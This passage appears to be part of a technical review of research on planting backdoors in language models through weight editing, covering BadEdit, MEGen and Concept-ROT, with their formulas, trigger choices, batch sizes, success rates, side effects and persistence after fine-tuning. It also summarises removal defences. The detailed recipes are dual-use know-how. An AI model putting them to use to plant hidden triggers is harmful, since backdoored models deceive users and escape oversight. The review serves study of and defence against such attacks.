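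This change alone raised the average score on general tasks only from 28 to 39. Another method, which learned almost none of the facts and so presumably did little damage, scored 57. Training on several facts at a time, instead of updating the weights after each one, recovered much more of the lost ability. Averaging over facts makes each update steadier and less tailored to a single example.

The choice of weights also mattered. Yang and colleagues trained 160 different parts of Llama 3 8B separately, and nearly every one could store the 1,000 facts. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit can work in many layers. General abilities suffered least when training changed only one MLP matrix in a later layer. But the model answered rephrased questions best when early layers were trained, so there is a trade-off between making a fact hold up under rewording and preserving the model's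 general abilities.

The resulting method, LocFT-BF, published at ICLR in 2026, combines repeated passes, small batches and a single well-chosen location. Yang and colleagues report that it sustains 100,000 edits and works on models with up to 72 billion parameters without reducing their general abilities. ROME and MEMIT therefore collapse after 1,000 edits because of how they edit, since the same kind of model can hold far more new associations if it is trained on them together. A backdoor needs only a few key-value pairs, so it should avoid most of the damage that builds up over many edits.

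## BadEdit: a trigger stored with fifteen examples

Li and colleagues presented BadEdit at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, and measured how much it damages the rest of the model. In their scenario, an attacker downloads an open model, edits it and uploads it again as a capable general model. People who download it may use it directly or train it further on their own data. The attacker never sees that data and works with only 15 examples that resemble the target task.

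### Several keys for one trigger

Li and colleagues start with ordinary examples, such as film reviews with their correct labels. They copy each one, insert the trigger at a random position and replace the correct label with the attacker's. Each triggered copy supplies its own key-value pair. They find the key and value as ROME does, except that they read the key at the trigger's token and search for a value that makes the attacker's answer most likely.

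The keys form the columns of a matrix K_b, and the values form the columns of V_b. These texts share only the trigger and the task format, so an edit that maps all their keys to the attacker's answer should also work when the trigger appears in a new text.

The two-dimensional example from the first section shows the benefit and a drawback of storing more than one key. The trigger produced the key (1, 1) in one text and (1, 0.5) in another. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the layer's second output by 2 in both cases. If the edit uses the batch formula to store only the first key, it adds 1.11 for the first text and 0.67 for the second. If it stores both keys, it adds 1.47 and 0.93, so the trigger works better in each text. But storing both also raises the amount added for an ordinary text with the key (3, 0) from 0.67 to 1.2, because both trigger keys lie partly in the direction that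 ordinary text uses most.

### A second edit to protect the task

BadEdit tries to limit this kind of damage by also storing the correct answers to the clean examples. If K_c and V_c hold their keys and values, the full change to the matrix is

Δ = R_b K_bᵀ (C + K_b K_bᵀ)⁻¹ + R_c K_cᵀ (C + K_c K_cᵀ)⁻¹

where R_b = V_b − WK_b and R_c = V_c − WK_c are the gaps between the wanted and current values. Each term is the batch formula from the first section, applied once to the triggered examples and once to the clean ones.

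The trigger term contains no clean keys, so only C limits its effect on clean examples. In the worked example, the model already returns the right output for the ordinary text, so R_c is zero, the clean edit changes nothing, and the disturbance of 1.2 remains.

Later batches can repair some of this disturbance. Li and colleagues divide the examples into small batches and edit the model once per batch, remeasuring the gaps each time. If a later batch contains a similar ordinary text, the gap for that text is −1.2, and the clean edit alone reduces the disturbance to about 0.37.

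In practice R_c is seldom zero, because optimizing V_c makes the correct answers more likely than before. The clean edit therefore also teaches the model a little of the task. The clean film reviews all had the same label, so Li and colleagues left some of them out to keep the model from learning to favour that label.

Small batches also made the backdoor stronger. Li and colleagues tried eight triggers in GPT-2 XL on a task based on CounterFact. With a few large batches, four of the triggers never worked, and the best succeeded 76% of the time. With more and smaller batches, all eight succeeded at least 86% of the time. They think that large batches mix conflicting information from different examples. The formula suggests that more batches may also help because a batch edit closes only part of the gap, and each later batch can close some of what is left.

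Like MEMIT, BadEdit spreads each edit over consecutive MLP layers. For the main experiments, Li and colleagues chose three layers based on the causal tracing results in the ROME paper. In GPT-2 XL, edits across a broad range of middle layers succeeded almost every time, while edits to the first ten or last five layers worked much less well. Accuracy on clean reviews barely changed, whichever layers were edited.

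### Success and side effects on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Li and colleagues attacked four tasks: classifying a film review as positive or negative (SST-2), sorting a news item into one of four topics (AGNews), naming a person's mother tongue (CounterFact), and giving an opinion on a topic (ConvSent). On the first three, the attack success rate was between 99.8% and 100% for both models. On ConvSent, where the attacker wanted a negative reply about any topic, it was 96.4% for GPT-2 XL and 96.9% for GPT-J. Planting a backdoor on a single graphics processor took 120 seconds for GPT-2 XL and 380 seconds for GPT-J.

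The next table gives scores, in per cent, on inputs without the trigger. To check for damage outside the attacked task, Li and colleagues also tested the models with the SST-2 backdoor on CoQA, which has conversational questions about a passage, and ZsRE, which has factual questions.

| Clean test | GPT-2 XL, unedited | GPT-2 XL, edited | GPT-J, unedited | GPT-J, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, no examples in the prompt | 57.80 | 57.80 | 64.22 | 64.33 |
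| SST-2, with examples in the prompt | 86.12 | 86.08 | 92.66 | 92.55 |
| AGNews, no examples in the prompt | 51.88 | 52.22 | 61.48 | 62.53 |
| AGNews, with examples in the prompt | 61.23 | 60.91 | 68.90 | 68.87 |
| CounterFact accuracy | 42.41 | 41.82 | 44.53 | 45.45 |
| CoQA, exact match | 44.50 | 44.30 | 55.60 | 55.50 |
| ZsRE accuracy | 34.10 | 34.09 | 38.88 | 38.57 |

The unchanged score of 57.80% on SST-2 is weak evidence that the edit preserved accuracy, because the model had little accuracy to lose. In the same setting, unedited GPT-2 XL had an attack success rate of zero, so it almost never gave the attacker's label to a review that deserved the other one. Since it was right only 57.80% of the time, it was probably giving nearly every review the same label. The scores with examples in the prompt are better evidence, because there the model could do the task well and lost only 0.04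 points.

The CoQA results also support the claim of low damage, since the edit was unrelated to answering questions about a passage. But two question-answering tests cover only a small part of what a model can do. Li and colleagues reported no false trigger rate and did not measure perplexity, which Yang and colleagues found to be a good warning sign of damage from editing.

For free text, the BadEdit paper compared the models' replies to untriggered ConvSent questions before and after the edit. The similarity was 97.8% for GPT-2 XL and 95.6% for GPT-J. After further training on general instructions, it was 97.7% for GPT-2 XL but fell to 92.2% for GPT-J.

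These scores cover only short replies. Li and colleagues capped replies at 30 tokens and drew each token from the model's three most likely options, which leaves little room for two replies to differ. Longer replies could be repetitive or off topic without affecting the scores.

The ConvSent edit also stored a fixed way of opening the reply, which is simpler than a general instruction to be negative. The model wrote the rest. In one published sample, it continued from that opening into racist hate speech, which was not part of the stored target. A backdoor's full effect can therefore be worse than readers would expect from its attack success rate.

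### Where the backdoor was weaker

Li and colleagues also tested BadEdit on three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, editing two layers in each. The table shows attack success rates and the loss of clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | SST-2 success | SST-2 loss | AGNews success | AGNews loss | CounterFact success | CounterFact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 100.0 | 0.74 | 98.38 | 0.02 | 97.80 | 3.17 |
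| Llama 2 7B | 97.55 | 0.61 | 98.86 | 0.01 | 91.59 | 2.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.69 | 1.63 | 96.33 | 0.14 | 96.80 | 1.12 |

The losses on CounterFact are small, but well above the "less than 1%" that Li and colleagues describe for their main experiments. Their exact size is hard to determine because the paper gives no unedited scores for these models, and elsewhere it states losses as a share of the original score instead of in percentage points.

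Larger models also seemed to need more examples. With 5 to 11 examples, the attack's success rate was considerably higher on GPT-2 XL than on Llama 2 13B, but with 15 it was high on both. The models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

The backdoor also depended on the wording of the answer. Li and colleagues replaced the attacker's label in the test prompts with a word of similar meaning. Without examples in the prompt, the attack's success rate on SST-2 fell from 100% to 61.5% for GPT-2 XL and to 58.3% for GPT-J. On AGNews it fell by 4 points for GPT-2 XL and 27 for GPT-J. Changing the format of the prompt lowered it less, by about 5 points on average and 18 in the worst case.

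This pattern fits how BadEdit chooses its values. It searches for values that make one particular word more likely, so the edit may raise that word's probability without changing how the model evaluates the review. A near-synonym becomes more likely only to the extent that the model already treats the two words alike.

Common words made weaker triggers than rare ones. With small batches, two everyday words reached 87 and 92% on SST-2, while the rare words and phrases all scored above 99%. With larger batches, the everyday words almost never worked. Li and colleagues suggest that the model has learned such words too well, and in too many uses, for one new association to dominate. In the formula, a common word's keys probably lie in directions that ordinary text uses heavily, where the preservation constraint limits change the most.

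Li and colleagues tested only single words and short phrases as triggers. They acknowledge that their method may struggle with triggers such as grammatical patterns, and that they did not try harder tasks such as answering questions about whole documents.

### How fair was the comparison with fine-tuning?

Li and colleagues compared BadEdit with three ways of training a backdoor into a model. BadNet trains all the weights on poisoned examples. LWP (layerwise weight poisoning) trains only some layers, here the first few. Logit Anchoring trains on poisoned examples while keeping the model's outputs close to those of a clean model.

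In the main comparison, each of these baselines had the same 15 examples as BadEdit. That fairly tests what an attacker can do with so little data, but it is a weak test of training itself, because a model with billions of weights can easily overfit to 15 examples. The SST-2 results suggest that this happened, since an accuracy of exactly 50.92% appears four times among the BadNet and LWP scores, probably because these models gave every clean review the same answer.

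In a separate efficiency comparison, the three baselines used the full SST-2 training set of 67,349 reviews, half of them poisoned. Their attacks then succeeded at least 99% of the time on SST-2, but their CoQA scores still fell much more than BadEdit's. The table shows CoQA exact match in per cent.

| Method and number of examples | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 44.50 | 55.60 |
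| BadEdit, 15 | 44.30 | 55.50 |
| BadNet, 15 | 33.40 | 37.50 |
| BadNet, 67,349 | 31.60 | 40.20 |
| LWP, 15 | 39.10 | 35.70 |
| LWP, 67,349 | 37.90 | 41.40 |
| Logit Anchoring, 15 | 34.63 | 36.73 |
| Logit Anchoring, 67,349 | 33.40 | 44.10 |

Li and colleagues describe BadNet's loss on GPT-2 XL as around 25%. This is relative to the original score, which fell 11.1 points, from 44.5 to 33.4. BadEdit's relative loss is 0.4%.

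The BadEdit paper attributes the damage in the full-data runs to the larger dataset, which it says changes the weights more extensively. But on GPT-J, all three baselines lost less with the full dataset than with 15 examples. At least for BadNet and LWP, the full-data runs also used a lower learning rate (the size of each training step), which could explain the improvement.

Of the three baselines, only Logit Anchoring has a term for preserving clean behaviour. Li and colleagues do not report how strongly they weighted that term, or whether they tried to tune any baseline for clean performance. They say they relaxed the conditions and poisoned half the data to raise the baselines' success rates. An attacker who cared about side effects would probably poison fewer examples and mix in ordinary text from other tasks.

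The comparison also lacks a control model trained only on clean SST-2 reviews. Long training on short reviews with one-word answers could harm a model's ability to answer questions in conversation even if no review is poisoned. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the CoQA losses comes from the backdoor and how much from the narrow training.

BadEdit's advantage in speed is much clearer. BadNet with the full dataset took about 65 times as long on GPT-2 XL and 43 times as long on GPT-J. BadEdit also did far less harm than these particular training runs, but that does not show that training must do more harm than editing. Yang and colleagues' work on fine-tuning facts, described in the previous section, gives some reason to doubt that it must.

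### Does the backdoor survive further training?

Li and colleagues also trained the edited models on the attacked task's full clean training set, as someone who downloaded the model might do. The backdoor mostly survived. After this training, the attack success rate in GPT-2 XL was 100% on SST-2 and 99.91% on AGNews. In GPT-J, it was 89.34% and 85.13%. When the models were trained on general instructions instead, the CounterFact backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time in both, and the ConvSent backdoor worked 82 to 84% of the time.

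The mathematics of training suggests why a backdoor can survive. A step of plain gradient descent changes the edited matrix by −η Σ gᵢxᵢᵀ, where η is the learning rate, xᵢ is a key from the training data and gᵢ is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. The response to a trigger key k therefore changes by

−η Σ gᵢ(xᵢᵀk)

If the training texts never contain the trigger and their keys are almost perpendicular to k, every product xᵢᵀk is small and the response barely changes. Real keys overlap somewhat, so the effect grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. (This is a simplification, because the optimiser in these experiments rescales each weight's step, and training also changes the other layers.)

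A later group found that fine-tuning on clean data largely removed BadEdit backdoors, the opposite of Li and colleagues' result. In *Lethe*, a paper about removing backdoors, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted BadEdit backdoors in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Before any defence, the backdoors succeeded on 98 to 100% of triggered SST-2 reviews. Fine-tuning reduced this to 1.5% for GPT-2 XL, 4.6% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for DeepSeek-R1. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), reported 1.9% for GPT-J after the same treatment, where Li and colleagues had found 89.34%.

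The most likely reason is that Chen, Sun and colleagues trained more aggressively. Both groups made three passes over the data, but Chen, Sun and colleagues used smaller batches and a learning rate ten times as high. Clean fine-tuning can evidently remove a BadEdit backdoor or leave it nearly intact, depending on the settings, so neither result supports a general claim about whether the backdoor survives.

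The stronger treatment may also reduce the model's general ability, but Chen, Sun and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks. They found that the models classified clean reviews better than before, as expected after training on that task. Their own defence, which merges the suspect model with one trained on a small clean dataset, reduced BadEdit's success rate to between 0 and 5.2% across two classification tasks.

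The extra steps central to BadEdit may not be necessary to make a trigger work on short classification prompts. In the same experiments, Chen, Sun and colleagues also planted backdoors with ROME and MEMIT, and both reached attack success rates of about 100% on SST-2 in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. In GPT-2 XL, clean accuracy was 87% with BadEdit and 58% with the other two methods. That gap could come from different prompts as much as from damage, because unedited GPT-2 XL also scored 58% in Li and colleagues' tests without examples in the prompt, and *Lethe* gives no unedited scores for comparison.

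### Re-tests on newer models

Other groups have had less success with BadEdit on models released after the original experiments. The table lists attack success rates in per cent, and a dash marks a task the group did not test.

| Group | Model | SST-2 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 100.0 | 99.95 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 97.6 | 98.9 |
| Chen, Sun and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | – |
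| Chen, Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 100.0 | – |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 98.6 |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 88.6 | 85.9 |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 60.7 | 57.0 |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.7 | 40.0 |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 10.9 | 0.0 |

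In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of backdoor attack under the same conditions. BadEdit worked almost perfectly on GPT-2 XL but much less well on two Llama chat models. On another task, steering the sentiment of free text, it had no visible effect on Llama 2 7B Chat. Without examples in the prompt, the model produced the attacker's sentiment in 40.5% of cases with the trigger and 45.5% without it.

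On SST-2, the rates without the trigger do not clearly show that the backdoor affects clean inputs, although Li, Huang and colleagues treat such rates as a sign that it does. The rates were about 50% for the larger models, but unmodified models scored between 52 and 59% on the same measure, presumably because the attacker's label is correct for about half of the reviews. The rates without the trigger do make the attack on Llama 3 8B Instruct look weaker, because its rate was 60.7% with the trigger and 48.1% without.

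Training worked better than BadEdit on these newer models. Li, Huang and colleagues also planted backdoors by fine-tuning small added matrices on poisoned data, using five attacks. On the sentiment task with Llama 3 8B Instruct, these backdoors worked 95 to 100% of the time, while BadEdit's worked 60.7% of the time without examples in the prompt and 71.1% with them. BadEdit needs far less preparation, but that matters less if the backdoor often fails.

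They attribute BadEdit's decline to the greater redundancy of larger models, which makes it harder to find the right key-value pairs to change. Size alone can't explain the results, because Li and colleagues reached 96 to 99% on the classification and fact tasks with Llama 2 13B, a larger model. The two models on which BadEdit did worst had also been trained to follow instructions. That training may have made them less responsive to an edit, or the original settings may have suited them badly. *DualEdit* (2025) likewise reported success rates of only 51 to 67% when it used BadEdit to make two Llama models comply with harmful requests.

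Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the lowest success rates in their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, for which they ran BadEdit on three small models from 2024 and 2025. Their measure of success is stricter than the others because it counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and whose correct label differs from the attacker's target label. This can leave very few inputs to count. Llama 3.2 3B classified only 32% of clean AGNews items correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four topics, so its 40% success rate may be based on only a few cases.

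Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that current models have more layers, which dilute an edit to only two of them. But the models they tested have 16, 28 and 36 layers, while GPT-2 XL has 48, and the original two-layer edits also worked on Llama 2 and Falcon. The survey gives no scores for the models before editing, so it is unclear whether the edits were too weak to matter or strong enough to disrupt the models without creating a backdoor. A poor choice of layers for the new models could also have caused the failures. The results are good evidence that BadEdit's recipe does not transfer automatically to newer models, but only weak evidence that those models resist backdoors planted by editing.

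## MEGen: backdoors in summaries and other free text

BadEdit mostly changed a label or a single fact, and on its one free-text task it stored a fixed opening for the reply. *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and published in Findings of ACL in July 2025) aims for a model that, when the trigger is present, still does the user's task but adds harmful content to the answer. In the 2024 version, the stored target is one short phrase that introduces the subject of terrorism, and the edited model writes whatever follows.

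The 2024 version covers five tasks. BadEdit also used three of them: film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AGNews) and factual statements (CounterFact). The other two are summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and finding the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in news text (CoNLL-2003). Most tests used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and a few used Baichuan2 7B and InternLM 7B. All three models date from 2023.

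### A trigger inside the instruction

BadEdit inserts its trigger at a random position in the text to be classified, so the words before the trigger vary. MEGen instead adds its trigger word to the instruction, such as the sentence asking for a summary. It treats the trigger and the wording just before it as one subject, much as ROME treats a multi-word name, and reads the key at the subject's last token, so the key represents the combination.

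For each editing example, MEGen searches for a target vector z = h + δ, where h is the current vector at that token in the highest edited layer. It chooses δ to minimise

−(1/N) Σⱼ log P(c | sⱼ, p(t, e))

Here c is the planted content, sⱼ is one of N random openings that the model generates, and p(t, e) is a prompt combining the trigger t with a text e from the task. MEMIT's batch formula then writes the change into several MLP layers. The objective has no term that rewards a correct label or a good summary, so the model can still complete the task only if the edit leaves enough of its normal behaviour in place.

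Llama 2 processes text from left to right, so the vector at the trigger depends only on the trigger and the text before it. In these tests the instruction comes before the review or article, so the trigger produces the same key for every test input that shares the instruction. This avoids the problem that led Li and colleagues to store several keys for one trigger.

It also limits what the success rates mean, because a user who words the request differently gives the trigger a different key. Qiu and colleagues tried 100 wordings of the instruction on each of two tasks, and the attack succeeded an average of 99.2% of the time on SST-2 and 94.5% on AGNews. But they chose a trigger and made a new edit for each wording. The method evidently works with many instructions, but no one has tested how rewording the instruction affects a backdoor already in the model.

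### How many examples the edit needs

The table shows attack success rates for Llama 2, in per cent, by the number of examples used for the edit.

| Editing examples | SST-2 | AGNews | AGNews, with examples in the prompt | CounterFact | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 96.2 |
| 15 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 66.7 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
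| 20 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.5 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| 30 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 | 91.6 |

On entity recognition, the rate was at least 99.7% throughout. An edit with five examples took 37 to 68 seconds, depending on the task, and one with 30 took 153 to 243 seconds.

On every task, five examples worked as well as, or nearly as well as, any larger number. Nobody tested fewer than five, so the results don't show whether fewer would be enough.

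The batch formula suggests why it levels off so early. The editing examples put the same trigger phrase before different texts, so their keys should be almost identical. Suppose n examples share exactly the key k, and let r be the average gap between their wanted and current values. The edit then changes the layer's output for k by

r · na / (1 + na), where a = kᵀC⁻¹k

In the two-dimensional case from the first section, where a is 1.25, one example closes 56% of the average gap, five close 86% and 30 close 97%. The disturbance to ordinary text grows by the same factor, so extra examples strengthen the whole edit without making it more selective.

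They can also make it worse. A matrix returns only one value for a given key, so the edit has to use the average of the values computed for the different texts. If those values conflict, the average may work poorly for all of the texts. This could explain the drops at 30 examples on CounterFact and summaries, but Qiu and colleagues report only one figure per setting, so an unlucky choice of examples could also have caused them.

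The uneven AGNews results with examples in the prompt need another explanation, because those examples come after the instruction and can't alter the trigger's key. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a more complex context weakens the trigger. If so, it does this after the edited layers have responded to the trigger, perhaps because the model also follows the pattern of bare labels in the examples.

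The results suggest that this backdoor needs little more than one key-value pair in each edited layer, provided the instruction stays fixed. The model can already write about the planted subject, so the edit only has to make it start. Training a backdoor into a model can also take a small share of poisoned data. *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* (2023) reported successful attacks on text-generation tasks with as little as 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. But in a 10,000-example dataset, that is still 100 poisoned examples, plus 9,900 clean ones. The 2024 version of *MEGen* doesn't compare the edit with a trained backdoor, so it doesn't show which approach does less damage.

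### What counted as a success

Qiu and colleagues judged the outputs in up to three steps. They searched each output for keywords, gave the outputs without a match to GPT-4 to look for the planted content, and then checked the remaining failures by hand. The later steps could turn a failure into a success, but nobody rechecked the keyword matches, so any false matches raised the success rate.

Such errors are likely in news tasks, since a correct summary of an article about a bombing may contain the same keywords, but they can't account for much of the success rate. Qiu and colleagues computed the same measure on clean inputs and found at most 1.4%, compared with 91.6 to 98% for triggered summaries.

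More seriously, the success rate does not measure whether the model did the task. A good summary with a planted remark counts the same as the remark alone. The 2024 version gives no accuracy or summary score for triggered inputs, so only its published samples support the claim that the model both completes the task and adds harmful content.

These samples fall into three groups. In the first, the model classifies a review, then produces the whole planted phrase and continues on that subject. In the second, it adapts the phrase to the input. When asked to summarise an article about a retired baseball player, it introduced him by his career, then called him dangerous and said he should be arrested. In the third, the model writes about the phrase's subject without using the phrase. On the entity task, whose news text dates from the 1990s, it started discussing the 2015 attacks in Paris, which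 it can't have taken from the input.

The samples read naturally enough, but they don't show how often triggered answers are this coherent. They also show that the model does not always repeat the stored phrase, so checking only for keywords could miss some successes.

### Clean performance and the limits of ROUGE

After edits that used ten or more editing examples, Llama 2 classified 90.1% of clean reviews correctly without examples in the prompt and 87.8% with them. On AGNews, it scored 67.0% without examples in the prompt. When the prompt included examples, it scored 41.6% after edits that used 15 or more editing examples. Qiu and colleagues call the losses on these two tasks slight. Exact-match accuracy on CounterFact rose from 33.9% to about 35%.

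They also suggest that the edit may have improved entity recognition. Accuracy rose from 5.7 to 7.1% for organisations and from 1.7 to 3.0% for miscellaneous entities, but fell from 7.9 to 7.7% for people. Scores this low are weak evidence that the edit helped or that it did no harm.

The paper scores summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The table gives these scores for clean articles, next to the false trigger rate in per cent.

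| Editing examples | False trigger rate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 28.01 | 8.78 | 16.50 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 27.60 | 8.30 | 16.11 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 27.61 | 8.30 | 16.11 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 27.62 | 8.31 | 16.11 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 26.97 | 8.06 | 15.53 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 27.48 | 8.42 | 16.01 |

The edit with 20 examples had the highest success rate, the highest false trigger rate and the lowest ROUGE scores. ROUGE-1 fell by 1.04 points, and false triggers explain less than half of that drop. They affected 1.4% of summaries, which could lower an average of 28 by only about 0.4 points even if they all scored zero. Most of the loss must therefore come from summaries without the planted content, so the edit also changed how the model handles ordinary articles. ROUGE can't show whether those summaries became less accurate, became shorter or just used different words.

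ROUGE is even worse at detecting the planted content itself. Suppose a 50-word summary shares 14 words with a 50-word reference. The common version of ROUGE-1 divides twice the number of shared words by the total length of both texts, so the summary scores 28 out of 100. Adding a hateful ten-word sentence, with no words from the reference, lowers the score to 25.5. If this happened in 1.4% of summaries, the average would fall by about 0.04 points, too little for anyone to notice.

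ROUGE is also a poor measure of fluency. Shuffling the words of a summary leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged, although ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L would usually fall. A well-written summary that words things differently from the reference can score badly on all three. Li and colleagues also compared untriggered replies before and after editing and found similarities of 96 to 98%. This measures change more directly, but it doesn't show whether the new text is better or worse.

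### False triggers in longer answers

The false trigger rate was higher for summaries than for any other task. It was at most 0.5% on SST-2 and entity recognition, 0.3% on AGNews and 0.1% on CounterFact. On SST-2, it was zero with ten or more editing examples.

Longer answers give a planted phrase more chances to appear. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting the phrase, the error rate would be 0.01% for a one-token label and about 1% for a 100-token summary. Keyword matches may also contribute, because the rates were generally higher on the three news-based tasks. Running the unedited model on the same articles would separate the two causes, but the 2024 version does not report that test.

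All these rates are based on small counts. Qiu and colleagues used about a thousand inputs per task, and on a thousand articles the difference between 0.6% and 1.4% is eight summaries. Zero in a thousand is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The clean inputs also don't contain the trigger. MEGen can use an ordinary word as its trigger, so someone might include it in a request by accident, and the false trigger rate doesn't measure how often that would set off the backdoor.

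### What perplexity adds

Perplexity could fill part of the gap left by ROUGE, because it needs no reference summary. For a text of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability that a separate language model gives to each token after the ones before it. A fluent lie or a hateful remark need not raise the score, since the formula considers only how predictable the words are. If a 50-token summary has a perplexity of 20 and ten planted tokens follow with a perplexity of 30, the whole text scores 21.4. Ordinary summaries can easily differ by more than that.

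In the 2024 version, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of the inputs after adding the trigger, so the scores do not measure the edited model's writing. The average was 36.8 for SST-2, 82.6 for summarisation and 453.0 for entity recognition. The twelvefold range probably reflects the kind of text in each dataset, since the trigger is only a small addition. To measure fluency, they would have needed to score the model's answers, with and without the trigger, before and after editing.

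### Other models and further training

The smaller tests on other models show more damage. All figures are in per cent.

| Model and task | Editing examples | Clean score before | Clean score after | False trigger rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 7B, SST-2 | 5 | 89.90 | 70.75 | 0.45 | 99.77 |
| Baichuan2 7B, CounterFact | 30 | 42.44 | 41.94 | 0.00 | 83.08 |
| InternLM 7B, SST-2 | 5 | 89.79 | 88.76 | 0.00 | 90.71 |
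| InternLM 7B, CounterFact | 15 | 37.63 | 37.63 | 0.00 | 93.89 |

The SST-2 edit lowered Baichuan2's clean accuracy by 19 points, although Qiu and colleagues say the attack performs well on that model, including on clean accuracy. The false trigger rate was only 0.45% because the model was misclassifying reviews without producing the planted content, so a low rate doesn't show that clean performance is intact. The tests also didn't cover abilities outside the attacked task, which Li and colleagues checked with CoQA.

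Further training repaired the loss without removing the backdoor. After training on clean SST-2 reviews, the edited Baichuan2 scored 96.55%, exactly the same as an unedited copy with the same training, and the trigger still worked 96.3% of the time. In Llama 2, it worked 92 to 94% of the time after training on SST-2 and 95 to 98% after AGNews, with no false triggers on either. (The paper gives the AGNews training set as 7,600 items, the size of that dataset's standard test set, so the clean accuracy of about 90% after training may be inflated.)

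Qiu and colleagues used QLoRA for this training, which stores the original weights at lower precision, freezes them and trains small added matrices. The planted change therefore stays in the model, and the added matrices can only counteract it. Training that updates the edited weights directly would be a harder test of the backdoor.

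## Concept-ROT: a subject as the trigger

Backdoors made with BadEdit and MEGen activate only when the prompt contains particular words. *Concept-ROT* (ICLR 2025), by Grimes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, makes a whole subject the trigger. A model edited this way might answer questions about sculpture normally but refuse questions about computer science, even if the computer science questions share no technical terms.

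Subject triggers predate *Concept-ROT*, though its abstract calls this an entirely new class of attack. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) planted them through training data. The attacker collects varied requests on a topic, has another model answer them under an extra instruction, and then removes that instruction from the training examples. The trained model learns to behave as if the instruction were present whenever the topic comes up. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) already treats concept-based triggers as a separate category. *Concept-ROT* is new in planting such a trigger with a single rank-one edit, made with about 50 example questions.

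### A direction as the key

The method depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes as the idea that abstract concepts correspond approximately to linear subspaces of the model's internal vectors. In the simplest case, the subspace is a single direction. If the concept is computer science, text about it produces vectors that extend further along that direction than other text does.

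Grimes and colleagues find the direction by running the model on questions about the subject, recording its internal vectors and extracting one "concept vector", here called c. A new prompt's concept score measures how strongly the prompt is about the subject. The score is the dot product of c with the prompt's internal vector x, q(x) = cᵀx.

ROME's key was an average over many openings before one name. Here the key points along the concept vector, so k∗ = αc, where α sets its length. The rest follows ROME with small changes, including a search for a value that produces the planted response. Putting this key into the detector from the first section gives

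s(x) = cᵀC⁻¹x / (α cᵀC⁻¹c)

If C treated all directions alike, this would reduce to q(x)/α. A prompt with twice the concept score would get twice the response, and one that mentions the subject in passing would get only a fraction of the response. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns such directions into weight changes for other purposes, also uses a dot product to determine which inputs activate an edit.

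With a realistic C, the concept score is only a rough guide to the response. In the two-dimensional example, if c points the same way as the key (1, 1), that key has a concept score of 1.41, and the ordinary text with the key (3, 0) has a higher score of 2.12. If the response were proportional to the concept score, the ordinary text's response would be 1.5. It is actually 0.6, because C⁻¹ gives less weight to the direction that ordinary text uses most.

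The key's length, set by α, also affects the error on ordinary text. For a fixed gap g between the wanted and current values, the weighted error is ‖g‖² / (α² cᵀC⁻¹c), so doubling α cuts it to a quarter. But doubling α also halves the response to every prompt, including those about the subject, so a long key is useful only if the subject shows up strongly in the model's vectors.

### From a graded response to a switch

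The edited layer has no threshold, yet the model either gives the planted reply or doesn't. Much of that sharpness can come from how the model chooses its next token. Suppose that, on ordinary prompts, the usual opening leads the planted one by 14 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), and that the edit raises the planted opening's score in proportion to the response s, by 20 logits at s = 1. The two openings are then equally likely at s = 0.7. If the model samples between just these two, the planted one has a 12% chance at s = 0.6 and an 88% chance at s = 0.8. If the model always picks the likelier opening, it switches abruptly at s = 0.7.

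A sharp switch can't separate prompts whose scores overlap. Suppose concept scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2, and average 10 for questions on the subject, 8.5 for questions on a closely related subject and 4 for unrelated questions. The table shows what happens for three key lengths if the model always writes the more likely opening.

| Key length α | Score needed | Subject questions missed | False triggers, unrelated | False triggers, related subject |
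|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 5.5 | 1.2% | 22.7% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 7 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 77.3% |
| 12.1 | 8.5 | 22.7% | 1.2% | 50.0% |

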